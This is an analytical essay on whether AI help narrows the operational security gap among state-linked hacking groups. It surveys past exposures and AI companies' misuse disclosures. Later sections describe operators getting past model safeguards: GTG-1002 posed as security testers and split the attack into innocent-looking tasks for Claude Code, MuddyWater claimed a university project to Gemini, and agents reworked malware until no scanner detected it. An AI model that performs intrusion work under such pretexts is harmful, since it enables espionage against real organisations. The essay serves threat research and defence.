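# Does AI assistance close the operational security gap for less skilled state hacking groups?

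## What operational security is and what closing the gap would mean

A state-linked group is a hacking group that investigators tie to a government, on evidence that ranges from solid to thin. Its members may be soldiers, intelligence staff, contractors, or criminals whom the government tolerates. These groups steal secrets and sometimes destroy systems. To keep doing so, they need operational security (OPSEC), which means hiding who they are, which machines and tools they use, and whom they plan to attack.

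Groups differ widely in how well they maintain operational security. Some have worked for years without anyone publishing anything about them, while others have revealed their employer through a careless domain registration. The operational security gap is the difference between weaker and stronger groups in how often and how badly each operation exposes them. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write code and explain technical matters for anyone who asks, so they may help weaker groups close the gap.

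The term "operational security" comes from military practice. NIST's *operations security (OPSEC)*, an entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security glossary, describes a five-step process: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures. The process mostly protects small pieces of unclassified evidence that an adversary can put together. The definition is meant for governments guarding their own plans. With hackers the roles are reversed, and the adversary is a security company, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service.

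### Hiding the operator and hiding the intrusion

Detection evasion is the separate skill of keeping an intrusion unnoticed inside the victim's network. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. Its *Stealth* entry covers most of what detection evasion involves, such as blending in with legitimate activity while leaving the defences intact. In April 2026, MITRE split the catalogue's single "Defense Evasion" heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which covers the sabotage of security tools (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

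Malware can evade detection even if its author's operational security failed before the first victim opened the file. For example, it could pass every scanner on the market but connect to a server that the author registered under their own name.

VICE's *Researchers Say They Uncovered Uzbekistan Hacking Operations Due to Spectacularly Bad OPSEC* describes a similar case, that of SandCat, a group that the security company Kaspersky believes to be Uzbekistan's State Security Service. SandCat bought zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about and are among the hardest tools to defend against. But the machines on which the group tested its malware had internet addresses that led to a domain whose public record named "Military Unit 02616" in Tashkent, a unit that an Uzbek court case links to the security service. Brian Bartholomew, the Kaspersky researcher,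 at first doubted that identifying the group could be so easy.

The reverse also happens: defenders catch an intruder within the hour and never learn who it was.

Some measures help a group avoid both detection and attribution, which is one reason people confuse the two. Rewriting a tool for each target defeats a scanner that looks for known code, and it also removes the shared code that an investigator could use to connect one victim to the next. Tests of AI models also combine the two. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) groups discovery evasion, attribution evasion and adaptation under "operational security". Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 40% of that cluster, but readers cannot tell from this figure how much of its success came from hiding the operator.

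### How an intrusion proceeds, and what an AI agent does in one

MITRE lists fifteen goals that attackers pursue. They pursue two of these before any contact with the victim's systems, when they gather information about the target and acquire resources such as servers, domains, accounts and tools. Then they get in, often through a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw, and run their code. They secure their access, gain higher permissions, steal passwords, map the network and move from machine to machine. Finally they collect files and send them out, or they destroy something. Meanwhile, they direct the compromised machines by exchanging messages with them through a command-and-control server. Real operations skip some steps and repeat others.

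Many of the traces that weaken a group's operational security lie outside the victim's network, in domain records, rented servers, email accounts and developers' test machines. The victim's defenders see only their part of the operation, but a researcher who can examine one of the group's rented servers may see every victim.

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps by itself. The software runs the model in a loop. In the test by Rodriguez and colleagues, a controller program gave the model a task, ran the command it proposed, returned the output and asked for the next command, until the model had solved the task or used up thirty turns. Attackers have run the same loop against live targets. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 under the label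 GTG-1002. The operators connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to open-source intrusion tools. The agent ran the commands itself, read the results and decided what to do next, from reconnaissance through to stealing data.

Somebody still had to build that arrangement, and it creates its own records: the operators' instructions, the agent's saved output and, unless the group runs an open-weight model, an account with an AI company. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and use them without the developer seeing how.

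### What "less skilled" means

Analysts usually call a group less skilled when it relies on borrowed tools, has few developers and repeats its errors. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, offers a more systematic way to judge skill. It uses six components from David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency (NSA): where tools come from, how operators use them, network communications, testing, persistence and operational security. It adds speed, mistakes and the scope of the mission. Operational security ranges from using one set of tools for everything, which makes a group's operations easier to link, to isolating every mission from the others. The operators of the Project Sauron toolkit used different infrastructure and techniques for each target and escaped public detection for at least five years. This approach takes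 money and time, adds complexity and, according to the paper, is probably out of reach for a small group.

Each of the usual signs can mislead, though. MITRE's *MuddyWater* (2018) entry places the hacking group MuddyWater inside Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The group has used publicly available malware, which MITRE thinks was probably meant to help it blend in with ordinary criminals. From outside, this disguise looks much like a shortage of programmers. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, expects even strong agencies such as the NSA to use the least difficult technique that still gets them in.

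A group can also be technically strong and still have weak operational security. The Equation Group, which the Belfer Center paper considers quite likely to be a division of the NSA, wrote malware that could survive a hard drive being wiped. Yet once Kaspersky had discovered the group, investigators could spot its code in targets all over the world. *OopsSec* (Bar, 2023), a conference talk on attackers' mistakes, summarizes this as "Advanced APT != Advanced OpSec", where APT is the industry's term for persistent, usually state-linked intruders. SandCat's operational security was weak even though the group had, in Bartholomew's words, "tons of money".

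The label describes how a group behaved over some period, and it is a poor guide to the state behind it. A government with an excellent signals agency can hand a job to a sloppy contractor. Guitton and Korzak (2013) warned in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. Guerrero-Saade (2018) complained in *Draw me like one of your French APTs* that his profession asks only whether an actor is sophisticated or not.

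Sampling is also a problem, because analysts can grade only the groups that somebody caught. Hagen (2026) finds that the way campaigns are discovered leaves predictable blind spots. Smeets points out in the same interview that Western security companies see mainly their own clients' networks, which Western agencies seldom attack. Some groups may therefore seem weaker only because they are watched more closely.

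### Four causes of failure

Whether AI can help depends on why groups fail. Most failures come from missing knowledge, missing labour, poor discipline or poor organisation. These four categories are provisional and do not come from the literature.

Another of SandCat's mistakes shows how hard it is to tell what caused a security failure. Its developers installed Kaspersky's antivirus on the machines where they wrote malware and left the reporting feature on, so the program sent copies of their unfinished work to Kaspersky. The evidence would be the same whether they didn't know what the feature did, had no time to build a proper test environment, knew about the problem but didn't bother to fix it, or had made nobody responsible for checking.

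**Knowledge** is what a language model supplies most readily, at any hour and in the group's own language. But a group that does not suspect a problem will not ask about it, and much of what exposes a group is specific to its own history. The registration that gave SandCat away dated from 2008, ten years before Kaspersky came across the group. A model cannot take a forgotten registration like that into account unless someone mentions it.

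**Labour** is probably where AI can help most. Building separate tools and servers for every mission used to require a large staff, and an agent that writes and rewrites code reduces the work of making at least the tools. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a sharp drop in the time and expertise needed for stages of an attack that once required both. Saving labour does not guarantee care, however. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, found that GREYVIBE, a group whose relationship to the Russian state is unclear, used AI heavily and still had repeated OPSEC failures.

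**Discipline** is harder for AI to supply. Bartholomew blamed SandCat's failures on arrogance and inexperience, and he said of state hackers in the region, "They just don't care". AI could make up for the inexperience. A model can also remind people of a rule, and software can carry out a step the same way every time so that nobody gets the chance to skip it, but people in the group must want these safeguards and resist bypassing them. Past behavior gives little reason to expect that groups will become more careful. The security company SafeBreach, where Bar works, assumes that groups will not necessarily fix such holes even after a takedown or a leak.

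**Organisation** covers training, tasking, turnover and pay. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) says that besides hackers, a serious force needs testers, system administrators, analysts, linguists, lawyers, strategists, and support staff who register accounts and buy tools. In the interview, Smeets adds that skills fade, and that some countries give operators six weeks of training while others have concluded that they need at least a year. A review of Smeets's book at American University notes that structure can itself cause exposure, for instance by blurring the line between military work and espionage. A language model cannot raise salaries, keep experienced operators from leaving or stop commanders from demanding quick results.

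The best argument that AI assistance would close the gap is that it could shrink the organisation that needs managing. Smeets himself says that an AI able to do a mid-level engineer's job could also write malware for an intelligence service, and that with good testing facilities this would allow operations on a scale impossible today. But *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) ties the ease of attacking to an organisation's skill in managing complex technology. A fleet of AI agents is also a complex technology, which a badly run group will probably manage poorly.

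### Three hypotheses

The skill floor is what the weakest groups can do with the people they have, and the skill ceiling is the most that the best groups achieve. AI raises the floor if it lets the weakest groups do more. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A group can gain either kind without improving its operational security. For example, a weak group may learn to break into a ministry and remain just as careless about its servers. AI can also raise the ceiling. If strong groups improve as much as weak ones, the gap stays the same, although investigators see less of every group's activity.

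Three rival hypotheses follow.

- AI closes the gap. Weaker groups should then suffer fewer exposures per operation, and their rate should approach that of stronger groups.
- AI raises output only. Weaker groups should run more operations with the same error rate, so total exposures grow in step with activity.
- AI adds new errors. Investigators should find kinds of traces that did not exist before, such as an agent's logs. This can happen alongside either of the others.

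The difference is easier to see with a hypothetical weak group that runs ten operations a year, exposes itself in one out of five, and then uses AI to quadruple its output.

| | Operations a year | Exposures per operation | Exposures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| AI closes the gap | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| AI raises output only | 40 | 0.20 | 8 |
| AI adds new errors | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |

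In the second row, the group's exposure rate per operation falls by three quarters, but its yearly number of exposures stays the same. Its chance of at least one exposure in a year also barely changes, from 89% before AI to 87% after. This assumes that operations fail independently, so that the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate per operation and *n* is the number of operations. Running more operations can therefore mask a real improvement in operational security. Severity also matters, because one exposure that reveals an officer's name does more damage than ten that each lead to the loss of a rented server.

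Counting techniques or malware samples does not help to choose between the three hypotheses. All of them predict more samples, because a model can keep producing variants of one program. Technique counts have also performed poorly as a measure of danger. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account used 16 techniques from MITRE's catalogue, a breadth that five years earlier might have pointed to a well-resourced operation. Yet the number of techniques correlated with Anthropic's risk score at only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in that score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

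That score measures how worrying a case of misuse is, so even a strong correlation would not have been evidence about operational security. The same study found "defense evasion", under MITRE's old heading, in 84.4% of the accounts. That figure mostly counts people trying to get malware past security software. It doesn't show whether they were getting better at hiding their identities, for example by not paying for servers under their own names.

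Settling the question would require comparing the number of exposures per operation for weaker and stronger groups, before and after they started using AI. Nobody knows the total number of operations, because an operation with perfect operational security is never counted.

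## How state-linked groups have exposed themselves

Investigators were identifying state-linked hackers long before hackers could get advice from language models. The seven cases below have no known link to AI, so they provide a baseline for judging later changes. In five, the group exposed itself, and in the other two, someone copied the group's files and published them.

### APT1 and the habits of its operators

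In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese group it called APT1. Mandiant (2013) counted 141 victim organisations since 2006 and concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The evidence was extensive but circumstantial. The group and the unit had the same mission, worked in the same part of Shanghai and needed resources on the same scale. Mandiant left open one alternative, that a secret and well-funded Chinese organisation was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

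The operators made themselves much easier to identify by logging in to social media from the servers they used for intrusions. China's censorship system blocks Facebook and Twitter, and the operators' servers were abroad, so logging in through them was the easiest way to reach an account. Anyone watching a server could then connect the account to the attacks.

An operator who called himself UglyGorilla left the longest trail. In January 2004 he asked a professor, on a website of the Chinese army's newspaper, whether China had cyber troops. That October he registered one of APT1's domains with the email address from his forum profile. An account under the same nickname on a Chinese programmers' site listed the name Wang Dong in 2006, and a year later he signed a piece of malware. In 2011 the hacker collective Anonymous published the user accounts of rootkit.com, a security research site, which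 showed that UglyGorilla had signed up from a block of Shanghai internet addresses that APT1 used.

A second operator, DOTA, opened dozens of email accounts, mostly for phishing. DOTA gave Google a Shanghai mobile number and entered the confirmation code within seconds of Google texting it. Mandiant was observing the session on a compromised machine. It never found DOTA's real name, but it thinks one of DOTA's passwords abbreviated the name of a unit in the army's hierarchy (second bureau, third division, first section).

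The group's domain registrations were just as uneven. Of 107 registrations, 24 listed Shanghai as the city. Others listed invented American addresses, including one in Ohio with a misspelt town and a Chinese telephone prefix. Mandiant inferred that only some of the people registering domains had tried to hide the group's location, and that nobody had fully coordinated them.

UglyGorilla's obvious signatures became rarer as he gained experience. But he still held the 2004 domain when Mandiant published its report, and somebody had extended its registration five months earlier. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the unit, including Wang Dong.

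### Four officers and 305 cars

In April 2018 four Russians travelled to The Hague to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Dutch military intelligence caught them, and in October the Dutch and British authorities named them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They had travelled on diplomatic passports, two of which had consecutive numbers.

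The investigative outlet Bellingcat then checked the names against Russian databases from 2002 to 2014 and found that they were real. The GRU knew how to provide false identities, since the two officers implicated in the Skripal poisoning of the same year had used them.

A vehicle database from 2011 listed a Lada belonging to one of the four, Alexey Morenets, at the address of Unit 26165, which Dutch and American investigators describe as the GRU's hacking department. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) describes a search for every other car registered at that address. It produced the full names and passport numbers of 305 people and, in most cases, their mobile numbers. Bellingcat qualified its conclusion with an "if", because an address in a database doesn't prove that each of them worked for the unit.

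*How a Blunder Unmasked 305 Russian GRU Agents* (Dettmer, 2018) cites security analysts who say the intelligence officers wanted these registrations so they could avoid traffic fines, including fines for drunken driving. The registrations were a private convenience unrelated to any hacking operation, so an operator preparing for The Hague would have had little reason to think about them. They were also years old by then, and hundreds of people had apparently done the same thing, so one careful officer could not have fixed the problem.

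### Training videos on an open server

In May 2020, IBM analysts found a server that a suspected Iranian group had misconfigured. IBM calls the group ITG18, and its activity overlaps with that of a group better known as Charming Kitten. More than 40 gigabytes of files arrived on the server over three days, including nearly five hours of screen recordings (Wikoff and Emerson, *New research exposes Iranian threat group operations*).

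An operator had filmed the work, apparently to train colleagues. Some videos showed how to log in to an email account, copy its contacts, photographs and cloud files, and connect it to a program that monitors many mailboxes at once. The operator demonstrated some of these steps on the group's own fake accounts, one of which had an Iranian telephone number in its profile. In other videos, the operator tried passwords stolen from a member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy on at least 75 websites. IBM also learned that the operator moved on to the next password when a site required a second proof of identity.

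IBM made this public in 2020, so the group could have learned from it. A year later, Wikoff, Emerson and Gao reported in *Itg18* that the group was still leaving archives of stolen data in open directories, which are server folders that anyone on the internet can list and download. They found about 120 gigabytes taken from roughly 20 people, most of them connected with Iran's reformist movement. The group's infrastructure also contained an Android spying tool that nobody had previously tied to the group. In total, IBM had seen almost two terabytes of compressed stolen data on the group's public servers since 2018.

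The group's reaction to exposure is more informative than the original mistake. Wikoff and colleagues expected ITG18 to carry on regardless of publicity because its operations kept succeeding. If exposure does a group so little harm, the group has little reason to try to prevent it, whether or not it has a language model to help.

### Patchwork infects itself

Security companies place the hacking group Patchwork in India. Its tie to the Indian state is an inference, largely from its choice of targets. In *Patchwork APT caught in its own web* (2022), the security company Malwarebytes reported that the group had infected one of its own computers with its spying program, which captured keystrokes and screenshots from the group's operators. Malwarebytes could see the virtual machines they worked on and the services they used to disguise their connections. It also learned of several victims, including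 Pakistan's Ministry of Defence.

Malwarebytes judged the group less sophisticated than its Russian and North Korean counterparts, so it is probably the clearest example here of a group that analysts consider weak. The group kept operating after it infected itself. Arctic Wolf, another security company, described a new campaign by the group in 2025.

### The APT28 server of 2026

Few analysts would call APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, weak. It has been active since at least 2004, and the US Justice Department named it among those responsible for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. HEAL Security's *FancyBear Server Exposure Reveals Stolen Credentials, 2FA Secrets and NATO-Linked Targets* cites the British National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that APT28 is GRU Unit 26165, the unit whose cars are mentioned above.

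On 13 January 2026 Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, captured an open directory of 61 files on a rented server in Arizona. *Operation Roundish*, which Hunt.io published in March, describes the files as a complete kit for breaking into Roundcube, an open-source webmail program. The kit contained a fake login page, command-and-control server software, and code that ran when a victim opened an email. That code could copy the victim's mailbox and address book and quietly forward all future mail to the attackers.

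The open folder undid some of the operators' other precautions. They had scrambled the code meant for victims, which slows analysis, but they kept a readable version in the same folder. They also left a record of their commands, which included a connection test to the mail server of Ukraine's State Migration Service and logins to other machines. The operators were careful, however, with the mailbox that received the forwarded mail. Hunt.io searched for its name across all the major platforms and found nothing, whereas UglyGorilla had used one nickname for years.

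Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a collective of British and American researchers, later found another open directory on the same server. The directory contained stolen data and the campaign's logs (*FancyBear Exposed*, 16 March 2026).

The most often repeated figures about the case come from the second directory: more than 2,800 stolen emails, more than 240 sets of credentials, over 140 forwarding rules and some 11,500 contact addresses. HEAL Security presents them as part of Hunt.io's find, but Hunt.io did not report them. VPNCentral's *Fancy Bear server exposure reveals stolen credentials, 2FA secrets* credits them to Ctrl-Alt-Intel, so they rest on one team's count. Some of the press figures are also garbled. For instance, HEAL Security gives 256 accounts with stolen two-factor secrets, but the 256 must be log entries, because they cover only 108 addresses.

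HEAL Security also reports that the group kept using the server for more than 500 days after CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, publicly attributed it to APT28 in September 2024. The month is slightly off, because Zahorulko's *UAC-0001 aka APT28 Attack Detection* dates the incident to September but CERT-UA's alert to 25 October. The name she gives for the attackers' server belongs to a domain that Hunt.io found on the Arizona machine. Hunt.io's first capture came 445 days after the alert, and Ctrl-Alt-Intel's publication came 507 days after it. The 500-day claim therefore holds if the server stayed in use almost until publication, which seems likely because the logs record compromised inboxes up to March 2026.

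Reuters also reviewed the data and reported at least 284 compromised inboxes (Satter, 2026). More than 170 belonged to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators, 67 to the Romanian Air Force and 27 to Greece's top military body. Ukraine's Asset Recovery and Management Agency, whose chief was on the list of victims, told Interfax-Ukraine that the attackers had not reached its internal systems. Both accounts may be right, because attackers can get into an official's mailbox without reaching the agency's internal systems.

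The server's link to APT28 is less certain than the headlines suggest. Hunt.io has "medium-high confidence" in it and says it found 14 overlaps with an earlier campaign documented by the security company ESET. But Hunt.io labels four of those 14 techniques "new", meaning that ESET had not documented them, which leaves ten overlaps. Matthieu Faou of ESET told Satter that he could not verify APT28's involvement, and Feike Hacquebord of the security company TrendAI disputed it, though both agreed that the hackers had ties to Moscow. Taras Dzyuba, an official at Ukraine's cyber agency, confirmed in The Record's *Ukraine confirms suspected APT28 campaign targeting prosecutors, anti-corruption agencies* that all indications pointed to APT28. If Hacquebord is right, the server shows only that some Russian group was careless, and the 2018 case becomes the main evidence that a strong group can fail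 this way.

If the operators were APT28, a lack of discipline explains the exposure better than ignorance does. People who could write this kit presumably understood what a public folder was, and CERT-UA had publicly reported the domain. The operators may also have wanted to save work, because they ran seven different services on one machine, including the fake login page and a tool for tunnelling into victims' networks. Separate servers would have taken more work but would have limited what a single mistake revealed.

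It is also possible that nobody saw the old server as a problem. It kept collecting mail for more than a year after CERT-UA's alert, so abandoning it would have meant losing that mail for an uncertain benefit. Neither Reuters nor The Record reported how the operators reacted to the publicity. Apostol (2026), in *Russian Hacking Campaign Targeting Ukraine and NATO, Attributed to APT28*, mentions a separate APT28 campaign against home and small-office routers that came to light in April, so the group evidently had other work.

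### Files that other people took

In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published *APT Down: The North Korea Files*, by two people using the names Saber and cyb0rg. They had broken into a workstation and a rented server used by someone they identified as a member of Kimsuky, a North Korean group. The files included the operator's passwords, browsing history and records of phishing against South Korean government bodies. Other researchers noticed signs that the operator spoke Chinese, so the tie to North Korea is doubtful.

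That autumn an anonymous GitHub account began publishing internal Charming Kitten documents. They included staff details and work reports, and tied the group to the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It is unclear whether an insider copied the documents or an intruder stole them.

These two cases provide little evidence of how careful the operators were from day to day. A group can follow every rule about servers and nicknames and still be exposed by a disgruntled employee. A break-in suggests weak defences on the operator's own machine, and a model could give advice about those, but even well-defended organisations get hacked. Both exposures were severe. ITG18's open server showed IBM one operator at work, whereas the Charming Kitten documents described the organisation behind the operators.

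### Sorting the cases by cause

The table sorts the cases by the four causes of failure: missing knowledge, missing labour, poor discipline and poor organisation. "Main" marks the cause that best fits the evidence, and "possible" marks one that may have contributed. These labels are judgements, and for Patchwork in particular the public evidence would fit several causes.

| Case | How it came out | Knowledge | Labour | Discipline | Organisation |
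|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1, 2013 | Own error | Possible, early on | No sign | Main | Possible |
| GRU officers, 2018 | Own error | No sign | No sign | Possible | Main |
| ITG18, 2020–21 | Own error | Possible, at first | Possible | Main | Possible |
| Patchwork, 2022 | Own error | Possible | Possible | Main | Possible |
| APT28 server, 2026 | Own error | No sign | Possible | Main | Possible |
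| Kimsuky files, 2025 | Break-in by other hackers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Charming Kitten files, 2025 | Insider leak or break-in | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

On a generous count, five of the seven exposures depended on something a model could have told the operator. In every case where the group itself made the error, a model could have stated the rule that someone broke. Most of these rules are obvious, such as not signing malware and not registering a personal car at a secret unit's address.

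A stricter count includes only groups whose operators seem to have lacked the information, and there are at most three: APT1, ITG18 and Patchwork. APT1's UglyGorilla signed his work less as he gained experience, which suggests that he had something to learn, and ITG18 may not have realised in 2020 that its server was open. Patchwork's self-infection could have come from ignorance or carelessness. For APT1 and ITG18, a lack of knowledge explains only the early mistakes. UglyGorilla kept his old domain, and ITG18 went on leaving files in the open after IBM had publicised the exposure.

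This makes it less likely that advice alone will close the gap, but AI that does the work itself might help more. An agent could set up separate servers for each operation, which would have reduced the damage from the Arizona machine. It could also check regularly for folders left open. But the groups that skipped these tasks already had cheaper options than AI and did not use them. Ordinary software could check for open folders before language models existed, and a military intelligence service could always afford to replace a rented server.

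### What the public record leaves out

Seven cases cannot show how often groups make such mistakes, and well-hidden operations are missing from the record. Uneven observation can also make equally careful groups look different. Suppose two groups each run 100 operations and make a serious mistake in 10 of them, but investigators can observe 60 of the first group's operations and only 10 of the second's. If the mistakes are spread evenly, investigators will find six from the first group and one from the second, and the first will look six times as careless. Like the first group, a group that attacks the clients of Western security companies or reuses servers researchers already know will have more of its operations observed.

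A group's volume of activity has a similar effect. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) described APT1 as one of dozens of groups Mandiant tracked and among the most prolific in the amount it stole. A group that busy gives investigators more chances to catch it, so its mistakes may reflect its workload more than a lack of care. The two Russian cases fit this pattern too. Dzyuba told The Record that Ukrainian authorities had been tracking the broader campaign since 2023, and a country at war has good reason to investigate closely. Faou called the exposed activity a small part of Russia-aligned espionage, so the case includes no evidence from most of that espionage.

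Exposure also depends on luck and local conditions. Mandiant could place UglyGorilla in Shanghai partly because Anonymous had leaked a website's user list, and Bellingcat depended on a Russian vehicle database that outsiders could search. A spy from a country with better-guarded records might behave exactly like an exposed GRU officer and never be publicly identified.

Researchers' search methods also affect which causes seem common. Hunt.io automatically captures open directories, so it is easy to find many examples of that mistake. Internet scans can't detect poor training or a service's failure to give an officer a cover identity. Such organisational failures usually become visible only when they leave a technical trace, which then looks like one person's carelessness. The table may therefore overrepresent failures of discipline relative to failures of organisation.

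The same problem will affect any comparison with groups that use AI. Fewer published exposures could mean that weaker groups have learned to hide, or that they have moved to servers and targets that researchers watch less closely.

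## What AI companies report about state-linked users

AI companies can read what hackers type into their services while the hackers are still writing their tools, a stage that other investigators rarely see. IBM and Hunt.io, by contrast, found finished tools and stolen data on the groups' servers. An AI company's published account of misuse on its own service is called a provider disclosure.

### How a provider disclosure is made

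Many cases start with classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of forbidden uses such as writing malware. Others start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off the company about one of them, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about another in Kenya.

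Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people use and compare the conversations with outside evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes an unidentified user of Google's Gemini model who searched for particular email accounts. Soon afterwards, Google saw the same user attack all of them in a phishing campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector.

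Finally, the company bans the accounts, warns victims and authorities where it sees fit, improves its classifiers and publishes some of the cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed GTG-1002, the Chinese spying campaign run through Claude Code, in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts, and published the case in November.

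Every time an AI company reports on a state-linked group, it has learned something that the group presumably meant to hide. Groups that the company did not detect are missing from these reports.

### From debugging help to custom malware

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first prominent disclosure about state-linked hackers in February 2024. They named five groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, including APT28, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to translate, look up public information and fix code, but two had also asked how malware or running programs could evade detection. Microsoft saw no new kind of attack.

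In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a program that APT28 had used against Ukraine. The program got commands from an open-weight model while running on the victim's computer, which Google had not previously seen malware do in a live operation.

The same report describes a case more relevant to weaker groups. MuddyWater, an Iranian group that MITRE places within the intelligence ministry, used to depend on public tools. Google found it developing its own malware and command-and-control software with Gemini's help, sometimes claiming the work was for a university project. This appears to have made the group more capable. But an operator also gave Gemini a script that still contained the address of the group's server and an encryption key, and Google used these to disrupt the wider campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that reliance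 on language models had in some instances led to "critical operational security failures".

If the operator had not used Gemini, the address could have stayed in the script without any outsider seeing it at that point, so this is an error that AI use added. A model could have told the operator to remove the address, but only if the operator had asked before pasting in the script.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no breakthrough among state-linked groups. The groups used Gemini to write code, study targets and research known software flaws. APT42, an Iranian group whose activity overlaps with Charming Kitten's, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to win that person's trust. It also used Gemini to debug its malware. Google says it disrupted several of these groups based on their operational security failures, but it does not describe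 the failures.

Three months later, the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) used stronger language, describing a move towards using AI on an "industrial scale". One of its examples is help with operational security in the strict sense. APT27, which Google ties to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a tool that probably manages a relay network. Such a network passes an attacker's traffic through a chain of ordinary devices, such as home routers, so that investigators trace an intrusion to one of those devices instead of the attacker. However, APT27 is an established group that already knew it wanted a relay network.

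The May report also describes CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model had padded it with harmless code to disguise the malware's purpose. The model had also added comments explaining which blocks did nothing, and the hackers left those comments in.

### The 832 banned accounts

Most disclosures describe single cases. Guru and colleagues instead counted techniques across the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, summarized each account's activity, and matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE's catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 goals that the catalogue then listed.

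Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to help develop malware or other capabilities, and 84.4% used it for some form of defence evasion. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Suppose a user with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but nobody finds a victim. In a simplified version with three equal components rated from 0 to 1, this user might receive 0.9 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while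 adding them and scaling the result to 100 gives 60. Guru and colleagues wanted such cases to remain visible. They say the drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56%, although the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to users asking for more help inside live networks, and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A better model from Anthropic could also raise scores, even if the users and their plans stayed the same, because the score includes the model's contribution. The share also depends on how many low-risk accounts get into the sample. If Anthropic had documented 134 riskier accounts in each half, but 266 low-risk ones in the first and 105 in the second, the share would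 have risen by the same amount.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Because skill is part of the risk score, Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing it with the other components. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in those components. Removing it also left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order. This fits the idea that AI makes unskilled users more capable, because they could do things that worried Anthropic nearly as much as what skilled users did.

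But the way accounts enter the sample probably weakens the correlation. Anthropic can notice an account because its user is obviously an expert or because the activity is alarming. Unskilled users doing nothing alarming are therefore mostly missing from the data, which will make skill seem to matter less than it does among all users.

None of these figures measures operational security. The score has no component for how well users hid their identity, servers or plans, and the 84.4% mostly reflects detection evasion. An account had to reveal a good deal before anyone could classify it, which biases the sample against careful users. Anthropic had caught all 832 accounts, so the data cannot show whether hackers who use AI get caught less often than other hackers.

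### Four campaigns run through Claude

The individual cases show more about how users protected themselves. In GTG-1002, the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They split the attack into small jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The disguise worked for a while, until the sustained activity led to its detection.

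Claude also kept detailed notes on the services it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the progress of each attack. The notes let the operators resume work after a break and hand it over to colleagues. Few human hackers would write such a detailed history of a campaign, and anyone else who obtained the notes would have had one. Anthropic describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored but does not publish its reasons.

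GTG-20006 is the most impressive of the newer cases. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that connects this actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators set up AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware. When one did, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the malware until none of the products detected it. The operators stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. They targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrating on Ukraine and on makers of military drones.

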